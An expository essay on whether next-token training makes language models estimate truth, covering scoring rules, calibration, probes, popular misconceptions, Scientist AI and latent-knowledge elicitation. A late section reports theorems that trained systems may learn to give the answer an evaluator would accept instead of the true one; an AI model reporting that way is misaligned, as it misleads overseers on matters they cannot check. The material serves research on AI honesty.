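# Does Next-Token Training Produce a Model That Estimates Truth, and How Far Does It Generalise?

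## What next-token training optimises and what estimating truth would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called the corpus. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives high probability to the piece of text that actually follows. This is called next-token training. The idea is older than these networks. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to Andrei Markov, who modelled language as a chain of symbols early in the twentieth century, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 predicted each character from a look-up table of the characters before it.

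People now use the resulting systems to find out what is true about medicine, tax law or the capital of Australia, yet nothing in the training procedure refers to the world. Does a network that learns to predict text also learn to estimate what is true? If so, how far does that ability extend beyond the topics its corpus covers well?

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, $w_{<t}$, a model with parameters $\theta$ outputs a conditional distribution $P_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage.

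Training usually measures how bad a prediction was by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average of this number over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training changes the parameters in small steps to lower it.

Take the phrase "The capital of Australia is", with invented figures. Suppose it occurs 100 times in the corpus in much the same context, and that "Canberra" follows 80 times, "Sydney" 15 times and some other word 5 times. (For simplicity, treat each city as one token and the other words as a single outcome.) A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 has a loss of $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$ wherever "Canberra" follows. If it gives "Sydney" 0.15, its loss is $-\ln 0.15 = 1.90$ wherever "Sydney" follows. Here are the averages for three possible models, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

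| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Other | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 |
| More spread out than the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.704 |
| Nearly certain of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.937 |

The model that is nearly certain of the correct capital has the worst loss of the three.

This is no accident of the figures. Write $p$ for the frequencies in the text and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss splits into two parts:

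$$-\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v) \;=\; -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v) \;+\; \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions. Because $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. In the table, the entropy is 0.613, and mismatch adds 0.092 and 0.324 to the losses of the other two models. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves the same identity for whole documents.

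*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one whose expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. A weather forecaster whose pay depends on such a rule does best, on average, by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. A language model forecasts the next token, so its training loss is a proper scoring rule for what people will write, not for what is true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the event being forecast is "this token comes next", and that calibration on that event entails nothing about whether an assertion is true.

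That doesn't really settle the matter against truth, because the frequencies depend on everything that comes before the blank. "Canberra" might follow 99 times in 100 in an atlas, as "Sydney" might in a list of common mistakes. A good predictor has to pick up such differences, and the 80–15 split applies only when the context gives no help.

Real networks reach the minimum of the loss for only some strings. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted what follows each of a large set of strings in an 800-gigabyte corpus and compared the counts with the output of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with up to 12 billion parameters. The match was almost perfect on a fifth of the sample, which mixed short and long, common and rare strings. The worst mismatches came mostly from strings that occur once or twice. When a string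 has only one recorded continuation, the loss is lowest if the model gives that continuation a probability of one, but the Pythia models spread their probability over many continuations. They also fitted badly on some very common strings that have many possible continuations, so even plentiful data did not guarantee accurate frequencies.

These are small models by current standards. Still, the rare strings matter most, because most questions people type do not appear word for word in the corpus. For those questions, there is no recorded frequency to which the scoring-rule argument could apply, and the output depends on how the network generalises from similar text. A theorem about the minimum of the loss does not establish whether that generalisation favours truth.

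### Three claims about estimating truth

"The model estimates truth" can mean that its answers are usually true, that its probabilities match how often it is correct, or that it has an internal signal of whether a statement is true. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting another, though people often treat them as the same.

To test whether a model's answers are usually true, we can give it questions with known answers and grade the replies. The score applies only to those questions, and it also depends on decoding, the rule that turns a distribution into an answer. In the Australian example, drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities yields "Sydney" about 15 times in 100, while always taking the most probable token yields "Canberra" every time, even though the network is the same. If "Sydney" had been the more common continuation, taking the top token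 would have given the wrong city every time. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows that the right decoding rule depends on the goal: random sampling suits the imitation of human text, and a rule that always returns the same answer fails at that goal, however well it does on a quiz.

A model is calibrated to correctness when its probabilities match how often its answers are right. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete phrase, and a number that the model prints in its reply, such as "80 per cent sure". None of these quite measures confidence in an answer's meaning, because the same answer can be written as different strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this in *Trained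 on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 replies to each question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Calibration can then be tested over many questions, since answers with 70 per cent confidence should be right 70 per cent of the time.

A calibrated model can be inaccurate. If a model answers 30 per cent of hard questions correctly and has 30 per cent confidence in each answer, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions, though most of its answers are false. Matching the text does not guarantee that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Suppose that, on each of a set of questions, 80 per cent of writers give the same answer. A model that reproduces the text gives that answer a probability of 0.8, which is the right confidence only if the majority answer is correct on 80 per cent of those questions,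 and that depends on the writers rather than the model.

The claim about an internal signal is that some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, differ between true and false statements, and that the network uses this difference. A common objection is that a system that only predicts sequences cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this objection wrongly infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce.

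A calculation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) makes the reply more concrete. It considers text in which an answer is true with probability $\rho$ and otherwise random. A model with information about which kind of text it is reading has a lower loss than one without it. As the number of possible answers grows, the reduction in loss approaches $-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$, or about half a nat per answer when $\rho = 0.8$. A truth signal can therefore improve prediction, although the calculation assumes that false answers are random, and real errors like "Sydney" are not.

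Researchers usually look for such a signal with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. But a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable test set, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. They therefore propose four criteria. The signal should be accurate on questions where the model ought to do well. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same reading as the original. It should be uniform across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Finally, the network should use the signal, which researchers can test by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

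A model might also learn to track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether it is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test for this that uses the model's outputs rather than its activations. The prompt contains only obvious cases, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and the model must then judge surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and popular misconceptions. A model that had learned only plausibility would do badly. Over training, performance moved back and forth between the pattern expected from tracking truth and the one expected from tracking plausibility, rather than improving steadily.

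An internal signal does not guarantee true answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models from 2023 and 2024 ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one on about 1,700 factual questions. Rankings from a probe on the models' activations were on average 40 per cent better, in relative terms, than rankings from their output probabilities. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma, so the average is only a rough guide.

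### Base models and post-trained models

Those three models, like most systems the public uses, had more than next-token training. A base model has had only next-token training on a large corpus. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Part of post-training applies the same cross-entropy loss to example conversations. The rest uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training raises the probability of those that get a high reward, either because people prefer them or because an automatic check finds them correct.

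A standard version of the reward stage maximises the expected reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. As Aboulalaâ notes, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the Australian example, with a reward of 1 for "Canberra", 0 for anything else and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.80 to about 0.97. The model no longer matches its corpus, and it is more accurate because whoever assigned the reward favoured the correct answer. If raters had preferred "Sydney", the same formula would have lowered the probability of "Canberra".

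So a chatbot's accuracy and errors are both weak evidence about next-token training alone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training often harms calibration even when accuracy rises. The cleanest comparison is between a base model and its own post-trained version, using the same questions in the same format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) observes that earlier studies had tested instruction-trained models only in chat format, which leaves open whether the training or the format caused their poor calibration.

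### Ways a question can lie outside the training text

Researchers call a question out of distribution when it differs from what the model saw in training. This is simple enough to define for a classifier trained on ten thousand photographs, but much harder for a model trained on much of the internet. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical definition for natural language remains elusive. The term is therefore not very informative unless the writer specifies how the question differs from the training data.

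| Kind of distance | What the training text lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare topic | More than a few mentions of the fact | The record label of a little-known band |
| Altered form | The form of the question, though not the skill | A routine program in an obscure programming language |
| New combination | The combination, though not its parts | Two familiar operations on a word, never seen together |
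| Later date | Anything from after the corpus ends | The winner of the following year's election |
| Answer unknown to anyone | Any reliable statement of the answer | Whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even |

It is hard to be sure that an altered form is really unfamiliar to a model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) addresses this by training small models on machine-written children's stories that contain almost no spelling mistakes, so typos are new to them. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests large models on esoteric programming languages and compares the results with their performance in mainstream languages.

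A combination of operations can be more or less new to a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trains models on operations over strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with another, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test can then repeat a sequence of operations from training, join operations that appeared only separately in training, mix seen and unseen operations, or use only unseen ones.

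The corpus doesn't contain answers to questions about later events or to questions that nobody can answer, but the two kinds of question allow different tests. Accuracy can be measured on questions about later events, because somebody knows the answer by the time of grading. It can also be measured on an open mathematical conjecture once someone finds a proof. We will probably never know whether the number of stars is even or odd, so, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, we can only test coherence there, that is, whether the probabilities of "even" and "odd" add up to one.

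Success on one kind of unfamiliar input does not reliably predict success on another. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) tested how well models pick out expressions of time in text, comparing pairs of set-ups where one was clearly better on the ordinary task. The better one usually stayed ahead on longer, recombined and deliberately tricky inputs, and after a simple change of vocabulary, but its lead was much less likely to hold under a strong change of domain.

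### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal arguments show what an ideal predictor would do, but only if their assumptions about how people write are correct. Calibration measurements test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on a particular set of questions, and a well-calibrated model can still give many wrong answers. Training experiments come closest to showing cause, because researchers control how much of the text is false and in what way, but the models are usually far smaller than those in public use. Probes and interventions examine the internal signal, but only an intervention can show that the network uses what the probe finds. Factual tests are most informative on rare facts and popular errors, where how often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether it is true. Altered tasks help separate a general skill from recall of familiar examples, provided the altered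 versions were absent from training. Questions whose answers nobody had yet written down rule out copying the answer, but if the system was post-trained, success on them does not show how much next-token training contributed.

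## The argument that the likely continuation is the true one

People who write about the world are often right, so a system that predicts what they write should often produce true statements. Even severe critics of language models accept a version of this argument. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, describe such models as indifferent to the truth of their outputs, which is roughly what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by bullshit. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, they grant that if people are right more often than chance, a true sentence will be a more likely continuation than a false one. In that case, a chatbot may also be right more often than chance.

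Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People who write about a question are right more often than chance.
2. The true answer is therefore commoner in the corpus than the false ones.
3. Next-token training gives each answer a probability close to its frequency in the corpus.
4. The model's reply is either the most probable answer or a random draw according to the probabilities.

The conclusion is that the reply is probably true. The premise about training holds exactly only at the minimum of the loss. Real networks reach that minimum for some strings but not others, as Izzo's counts showed. The weakest step is the earlier inference that if writers beat chance, the true answer must be more common than any false one. Writers can beat chance even when a false answer is more common than the true one.

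Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that none of this gives a chatbot an intention to convey truth, and that good bullshit often contains some truth because that helps make it convincing. But something can be accurate without intending to be, as a thermometer is. Indifference to truth matters in practice only when the common answer isn't the true one, because the training objective then favours the common answer.

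### When the commonest answer is true

Suppose a question has thirteen possible answers, only one of which is right. A random guess would be right 7.7 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the documents on the question give the right answer, their writers do about five times better than chance. But if a model's probabilities match the documents exactly, whether its most likely answer is true still depends on how the other 60 per cent is divided among the wrong answers.

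If the right answer has a 40 per cent share and twelve wrong answers split the rest equally, each wrong answer gets 5 per cent and the right answer is eight times as common as any of them. But the right answer comes second with the same 40 per cent if one popular error has 45 per cent.

The decoding rule matters as well. Between a random draw and the most probable answer there is a common compromise: the system squares each probability, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and then draws. (Engineers call this a temperature of 0.5.) The chances of a right reply are then:

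| Decoding rule | Errors evenly scattered | One popular error |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 40% | 40% |
| Random draw after squaring | 84% | 44% |
| Most probable answer | 100% | 0% |

If a model always gives the most probable answer, even a small lead in probability decides every response. When writers' errors are scattered across many wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most common one even though most writers were wrong, and the model then gives it every time. But if one error is more common than the correct answer, the model is wrong every time, and does worse than the people whose text it learned from.

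The most probable answer is true only if the truth is the most common answer in that context. A random draw is right more often than wrong only if true answers make up more than half of the total. Writers can do better than chance without meeting either condition, which is why questions that attract one popular misconception, such as those in the test TruthfulQA, are hard.

A system that compares strings instead of meanings can rank an error above the true answer, even when the true answer is much more common. If the true answer has 40 per cent of the total, split evenly among nine wordings, each wording gets about 4.4 per cent, which is less than the 5 per cent of an error that everybody words in the same way. The frequencies are also based on documents rather than people, so if a thousand websites copy one mistaken page and the developers don't remove the duplicates, one person's error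 is counted a thousand times.

### How context moves the prediction

As with the atlas and the list of common mistakes, the frequencies that matter are those in similar contexts. Suppose that the documents with the popular error come from three kinds of source, again with invented figures:

| Source | Share of documents | Right answer | Popular error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias | 20% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
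| Forums | 60% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Fiction | 20% | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| All documents | 100% | 40% | 45% | 15% |

A good predictor has to estimate which kind of document it is continuing. Write $s$ for the kind of source. Then

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{answer}\mid s).$$

With no clue to the source, the popular error has a probability of 45 per cent and the right answer 40. If the prompt has a formal style that is ten times as common in encyclopaedias as in forums or fiction, the probability that the document is an encyclopaedia rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The right answer then rises to 75 per cent and the popular error falls to 19. In this example, even a style 1.3 times as common in encyclopaedias as elsewhere is just enough to make the right answer more likely than the popular error. If the prompt is clearly from a forum, the popular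 error has a probability of 65 per cent. If it is clearly from a novel, the other errors together have 60 per cent, because a novelist can change which city is the capital to suit the plot.

These shifts are consistent with accurate prediction, since 65 per cent of forum posts do contain the popular error. They explain why rewording a prompt can change a base model's accuracy without changing what the network has learned. But the probability of the right answer is a weighted average over sources, so it can't exceed the rate at which the most reliable source gives that answer. If the encyclopaedias repeated the popular error too, changing the style of the prompt would not help.

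### Predicting text by modelling the world

That limit assumes that the model can only reproduce frequencies from its sources. A stronger form of the argument starts from the fact that most contexts are new, so there are no frequencies to reproduce. For example, a network that has learned how tides follow the moon and the sun can predict the next figure in a tide table for a day that no document in the corpus covers, which it could not do by counting past strings. The people who compiled the table did the same calculation, so the likely continuation is also the true one.

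In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) generalises from such cases by considering what would happen if the loss on unseen text kept falling. In the limit, the model would have to learn every pattern that language contains, including common-sense reasoning and the use of recorded human knowledge. janus explicitly sets aside whether current methods can come near that limit.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, put the idea more strongly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that to predict the next token well, a network has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. He was answering the objection that a model trained on human text can only copy humans. A good enough network, he argued, could extrapolate how a person with exceptional insight would behave, even if no such person existed. When Patel asked where the insight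 would come from, Sutskever said from data about ordinary people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas the network would have to infer. He thought this would work to "a pretty decent degree", but not indefinitely.

In a second interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his earlier remark, which was about what very good prediction would require, while the later one is about the systems that existed in November 2025. So the argument can't settle how far a given network has got, because a network can have a low average loss and still model many parts of the world poorly.

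The loss is an average over tokens, so it rewards knowledge that helps with many tokens much more than knowledge that helps with few. Learning a fact that reduces the loss by 2 nats on one token in a billion lowers the average loss by two billionths of a nat. A rule of grammar or arithmetic that gives the same reduction on one token in a thousand lowers the average a million times as much. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise expect diminishing returns from a more complete simulation of the world. They think a model will probably represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant things that have little influence on the text.

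There is a further gap between modelling the world and producing truths. *Simulators* separates the trained network, which it calls a simulator, from the characters and events that appear in its text, which it calls simulacra. The comparison is with physics: one set of laws covers a goal-seeking animal and a rock, and the laws don't share the animal's goals. In the same way, a single network can continue the text of a careful physician or of a quack. What janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis is that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to the model's own. A more accurate predictor is therefore not restricted to more accurate characters. If the prompt looks like the work of somebody who is confused, better prediction means a better imitation of the confusion. (On the persona hypothesis, models sort writers into truthful and untruthful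 kinds, which experiments can test.)

### What a writer would say

Some critics conclude that the model learns only what a writer would say, and that truth plays no part in how it works. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes two prominent statements of this view. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that joins pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare model represents only which words are likely to follow others, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

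Here and in their later paper, Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model is trained to predict tokens but reject the inference that it therefore has no beliefs. They point out that an investor may care only about her returns, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory, too, an agent tries only to increase utility, but it must combine utilities with probabilities to choose well. Tracking which statements are true could likewise be a good way to predict tokens.

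They don't claim that tracking the truth must be useful. In some evolutionary models, creatures do better if they misperceive the payoffs of an interaction, and in others, learning from the environment isn't worthwhile. They therefore think that whether a language model has anything like beliefs is largely an empirical question, and their own tests of probes gave discouraging results. Their reply defeats the claim that a text predictor *cannot* track truth, but gives no reason to think that any particular one does.

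With the invented sources above, a model predicting forum posts about the single question benefits most from learning the popular error. Over thousands of questions, though, the true answers recur in encyclopaedias, textbooks and a fair share of forum posts. A network can represent those answers once and reuse them wherever a reliable writer appears, instead of storing each source's answers separately. This advantage of tracking truth shrinks if the false answers also follow a consistent rule that the network can learn, which is why researchers have trained models on deliberately contradictory corpora.

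### The writer and the world as hidden causes

A forecaster tossing a coin can't see its bias, but she can estimate it from past tosses and use the estimate to predict the next one. Levinstein and Herrmann use this example to explain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help to predict observed ones. They suggest finding out which latent variables a language model uses and whether these amount to a model of the world.

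Hubinger and colleagues base an account of language models on this idea. They imagine a network whose internal states correspond to aspects of the world, and which uses those states to predict what its "camera" will show. For a language model, the camera is the process that turns the world into training text. Events lead people to write, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect, filter and tokenise it. Given a prompt, the network infers which states of the world would most probably have produced that text, then predicts what text would come next. It can also infer earlier states of the world from later ones. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

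The network's inferences depend on what it has already learned, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations that are each reasonable given that knowledge. Hubinger, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, gives the example of a text in which he moves away from it. A model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while one with much more information might infer that there had been an earthquake.

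This view makes the gap between likely text and truth precise. Let $z$ be a complete description of the hidden causes, including the facts, the writer and the kind of document. The probability of the next piece of text $x$ is

$$P(x\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_z P(z\mid\text{prompt})\,P(x\mid z),$$

while the probability that a claim $c$ is true is

$$P(c\text{ is true}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{z\,:\,c\text{ holds in }z}P(z\mid\text{prompt}).$$

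The probability that a statement comes next and the probability that it is true depend on the same inference about hidden causes, but they can be very different. A model could give a popular error a 65 per cent chance of being the next statement in a forum and only a 1 per cent chance of being true. Next-token training directly rewards accuracy in the first estimate, and rewards accuracy in the second only insofar as it improves the first. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the model's distribution over what comes next.

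A prompt also cannot directly specify what is true. In the example that started this discussion, a camera films a diamond in a vault. We can ask for a prediction assuming that the camera shows the diamond, but not assuming that the diamond is there, because a thief could have put a picture in front of the lens. Hubinger and colleagues call the first kind of assumption an observation conditional. Similarly, writing "the following answer is correct" at the top of a language model's prompt specifies only that those words appear there, and people write such words above wrong answers too.

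They offer the hidden-cause view as plausible but not established. Among the other possibilities they list, a network that predicts well could be a loose collection of rules of thumb. In that case, nothing inside the network might correspond to the sum over facts.

### Training on who said what

If predicting text is different from estimating truth, one remedy is to train a model to estimate truth instead. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, propose this under the name Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model would instead give probabilities for the words that might follow that sentence.

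The proposal works in four steps:

1. **Label the text.** Software rewrites each record in one of two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a "communication act", with its source, place of publication and date.
2. **Treat the claim as a hidden variable.** Whenever a record has the form "A wrote X", the statement "X is true" must be among the possible explanations that the system considers, alongside others such as A's intentions.
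3. **Train towards the posterior.** The Predictor learns to approximate the probability of each statement given all the labelled data.
4. **Ask for facts.** A user who wants to know whether X is true puts the question in the factual form, not in the form "what would someone say about X?"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the labelling with the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset records only that the society published this claim in 2025. The claim itself is a hypothesis, and it should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Bengio called this process "truthification" in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Every record in the new dataset can be true because "someone wrote X" is true even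 when X is false.

The posterior in step 3 is $P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$, where $D_n$ is the labelled dataset, $x$ is the context and $y$ is the statement. $P_0$ is a prior, a broad initial distribution over possible explanations of the world that favours those with short descriptions. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. Because those probabilities affect how well the system explains the record, training can adjust the probability of "X is true" even where no record states the answer as fact.

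A small calculation shows what this could add to counting documents. Take the 45 documents with the popular error and the 40 with the right answer, and suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities and equally plausible beforehand. The 45 are copies of one page. The 40 come from five independent sources, each copied eight times. If an independent source is right 70 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are

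$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{5-1}\approx 30,$$

or a probability of about 97 per cent, even though the error is commoner in the text. The calculation needs a good estimate of who copied from whom and of how reliable the sources are. If sources were right only 40 per cent of the time on this kind of question, and the system wrongly assumed 70, the same method would make it confident for a bad reason. Relabelling therefore moves the problem from counting claims to judging sources. Bengio and colleagues keep the source and date of each claim partly for this purpose, so that the system can weight sources by their reliability.

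### What the accuracy argument assumes

One of the conditions Bengio and colleagues assume for accuracy is that, with enough data, the explanations with the highest posterior probability typically include facts about the world, and not only facts about who says what. They reason that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world. A single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people wrote in many places, whereas a theory without that fact would need a separate explanation for each remark.

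Bengio and colleagues also assume that the Predictor interprets a statement in the factual form as intended, even in subjects where nearly all the training records are communication acts. A politician's speech, for example, contains many claims but hardly any verified facts. They base this assumption on the way language combines familiar parts into new sentences, and on the many paraphrases, translations and contradictions that restrict what a statement can mean. They present both assumptions as premises to test by experiment, not as proven results.

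The remaining assumption is that, as training continues, the Predictor's probabilities converge to the posterior on almost all the questions users ask. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. Suppose the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent while the posterior gives it less than 90. The two then differ by more than 5 percentage points, and the assumption already makes such differences rare after enough training. The proof is correct but short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that real training would converge.

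Other conditions concern the data and the prior. At least one of the possible causal explanations must be correct, the data must be informative enough and not selected to mislead, and the mechanisms behind past events must also govern future ones. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, which can be confident and wrong if the data or the prior is poor.

In his talk, Bengio described the resulting honesty as lopsided. With enough data and computation, a confident "true" or "false" should be trustworthy, but the system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. For uncertain events, he proposed asking whether the posterior probability lies in a given range, say between 0.90 and 0.95, since that question has a definite answer. Asked what might go wrong, he said the hidden statements might come to mean something other than what their words mean. He had arguments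 against this but could not completely rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues make a proposal rather than report a result about existing language models. They specify what the labelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they do not intend the Predictor to start from a network trained on ordinary next-token prediction. They expect that ordinary next-token probabilities could in principle be recovered from the Predictor, but they do not expect a next-token model to already contain a usable estimate of truth.

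### What the impossibility result covers

Meaning drift is one form of a wider problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable system to report what it represents about the world, including on matters its trainers can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success. Francis Rhys Ward is also an author of the paper on the Predictor.

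They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes make an honest but false call. Under suitable conditions, the two properties coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty.

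The trouble begins with questions that the trainers can't judge. Suppose that an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and that every label in the training data is right. A system could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both get perfect marks in training. They differ later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a system of the second kind an evaluation simulator, and prove two theorems about it:

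- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn the pattern in them, every robustly capable system is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer. "Robustly capable" means that the system's answers earn the best possible expected score under every change of conditions considered.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems *may* produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

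The paper takes its title from the theorem about a flawless evaluator, but the theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that a risk exists without estimating its size. It applies only if the training method favours neither an honest system nor an evaluation simulator when the two score equally well. It would not apply to a method that favoured honest systems, whether because researchers could inspect their internal workings or because honest reporting was simpler to learn. The proof also assumes that the trainers and the system use the same variables to describe the world, and it covers only answers that state a single best guess, not those that report probabilities.

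For ordinary text, the theorem about learnable mistakes is the closer analogy, although a corpus isn't an evaluator in its formal sense. Friedl and colleagues note that honesty may still be the best policy when an evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable, but that predictable mistakes reward whoever learns to predict them. Similarly, in the example of the thirteen answers, the truth is the best single guess when errors are scattered, but a popular error can displace it.

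Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. They apply indirectly, because the Predictor reports probabilities and is trained towards a posterior rather than an evaluator's verdicts. But the evaluation simulator has a counterpart in a Predictor for which "X is true" has come to mean "a careful person would accept X after checking". If the people who prepare the factual records make no mistakes, those records fit both meanings equally well.

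Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that training should favour the ordinary meaning, which is the simpler and truer reading, because a hidden meaning that departs from it would need a longer description and would fit the rest of the data less well. The theorem doesn't refute this, since it doesn't apply to methods with such a preference, but it does mean that they need to show that training has one. They acknowledge that their design solves the problem only in part. They propose testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in form, one asking whether a claim is true and the other whether somebody asserted it, especially in subjects where the training data contain many assertions and few established facts.

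## Calibration in theory and in measured models

Some of the false statements that language models produce come from popular errors and unreliable writers, but a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones too, because no corpus contains every fact. If such a model continues the words "Her birthday is" for a woman whose birthday was not in its training data, it will probably give a date, because dates follow those words, and the date will probably be wrong. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement given in place of a true answer or an admission of ignorance. How often a model hallucinates depends partly on how much the corpus leaves out, which statisticians can estimate from the corpus itself.

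### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays 20 times, always correctly. Einstein's appears six times, Marie Curie's five, Darwin's three and Turing's twice. Four other people's appear once each, in obituaries. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention from the same source will be of a birthday the corpus does not contain. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953. Here the estimate is 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent.

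This works because a mention removed at random from the 20 can stand in for the next to arrive. It is new to the other 19 only if it is one of the four that appear once, so the chance is 4 in 20. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass for 19 mentions, but the difference is negligible in a large sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites proofs that, whatever the distribution, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so the estimate is very rough with 20 mentions but close with a billion.

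The estimate is a share of mentions rather than of people. Four of the eight people in the example appear only once, but they account for a fifth of the mentions. The estimate applies to future text from the same source, in which famous people will keep recurring. The share of all living people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus is far higher than 20 per cent.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

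Kalai and Vempala imagine a source, such as an encyclopaedia or a mixture of websites, that produces statements with fixed probabilities and never produces a false one. The corpus is a sample from this source. A model trained on the corpus has its own probabilities for statements, and it hallucinates whenever it produces one that the source never would.

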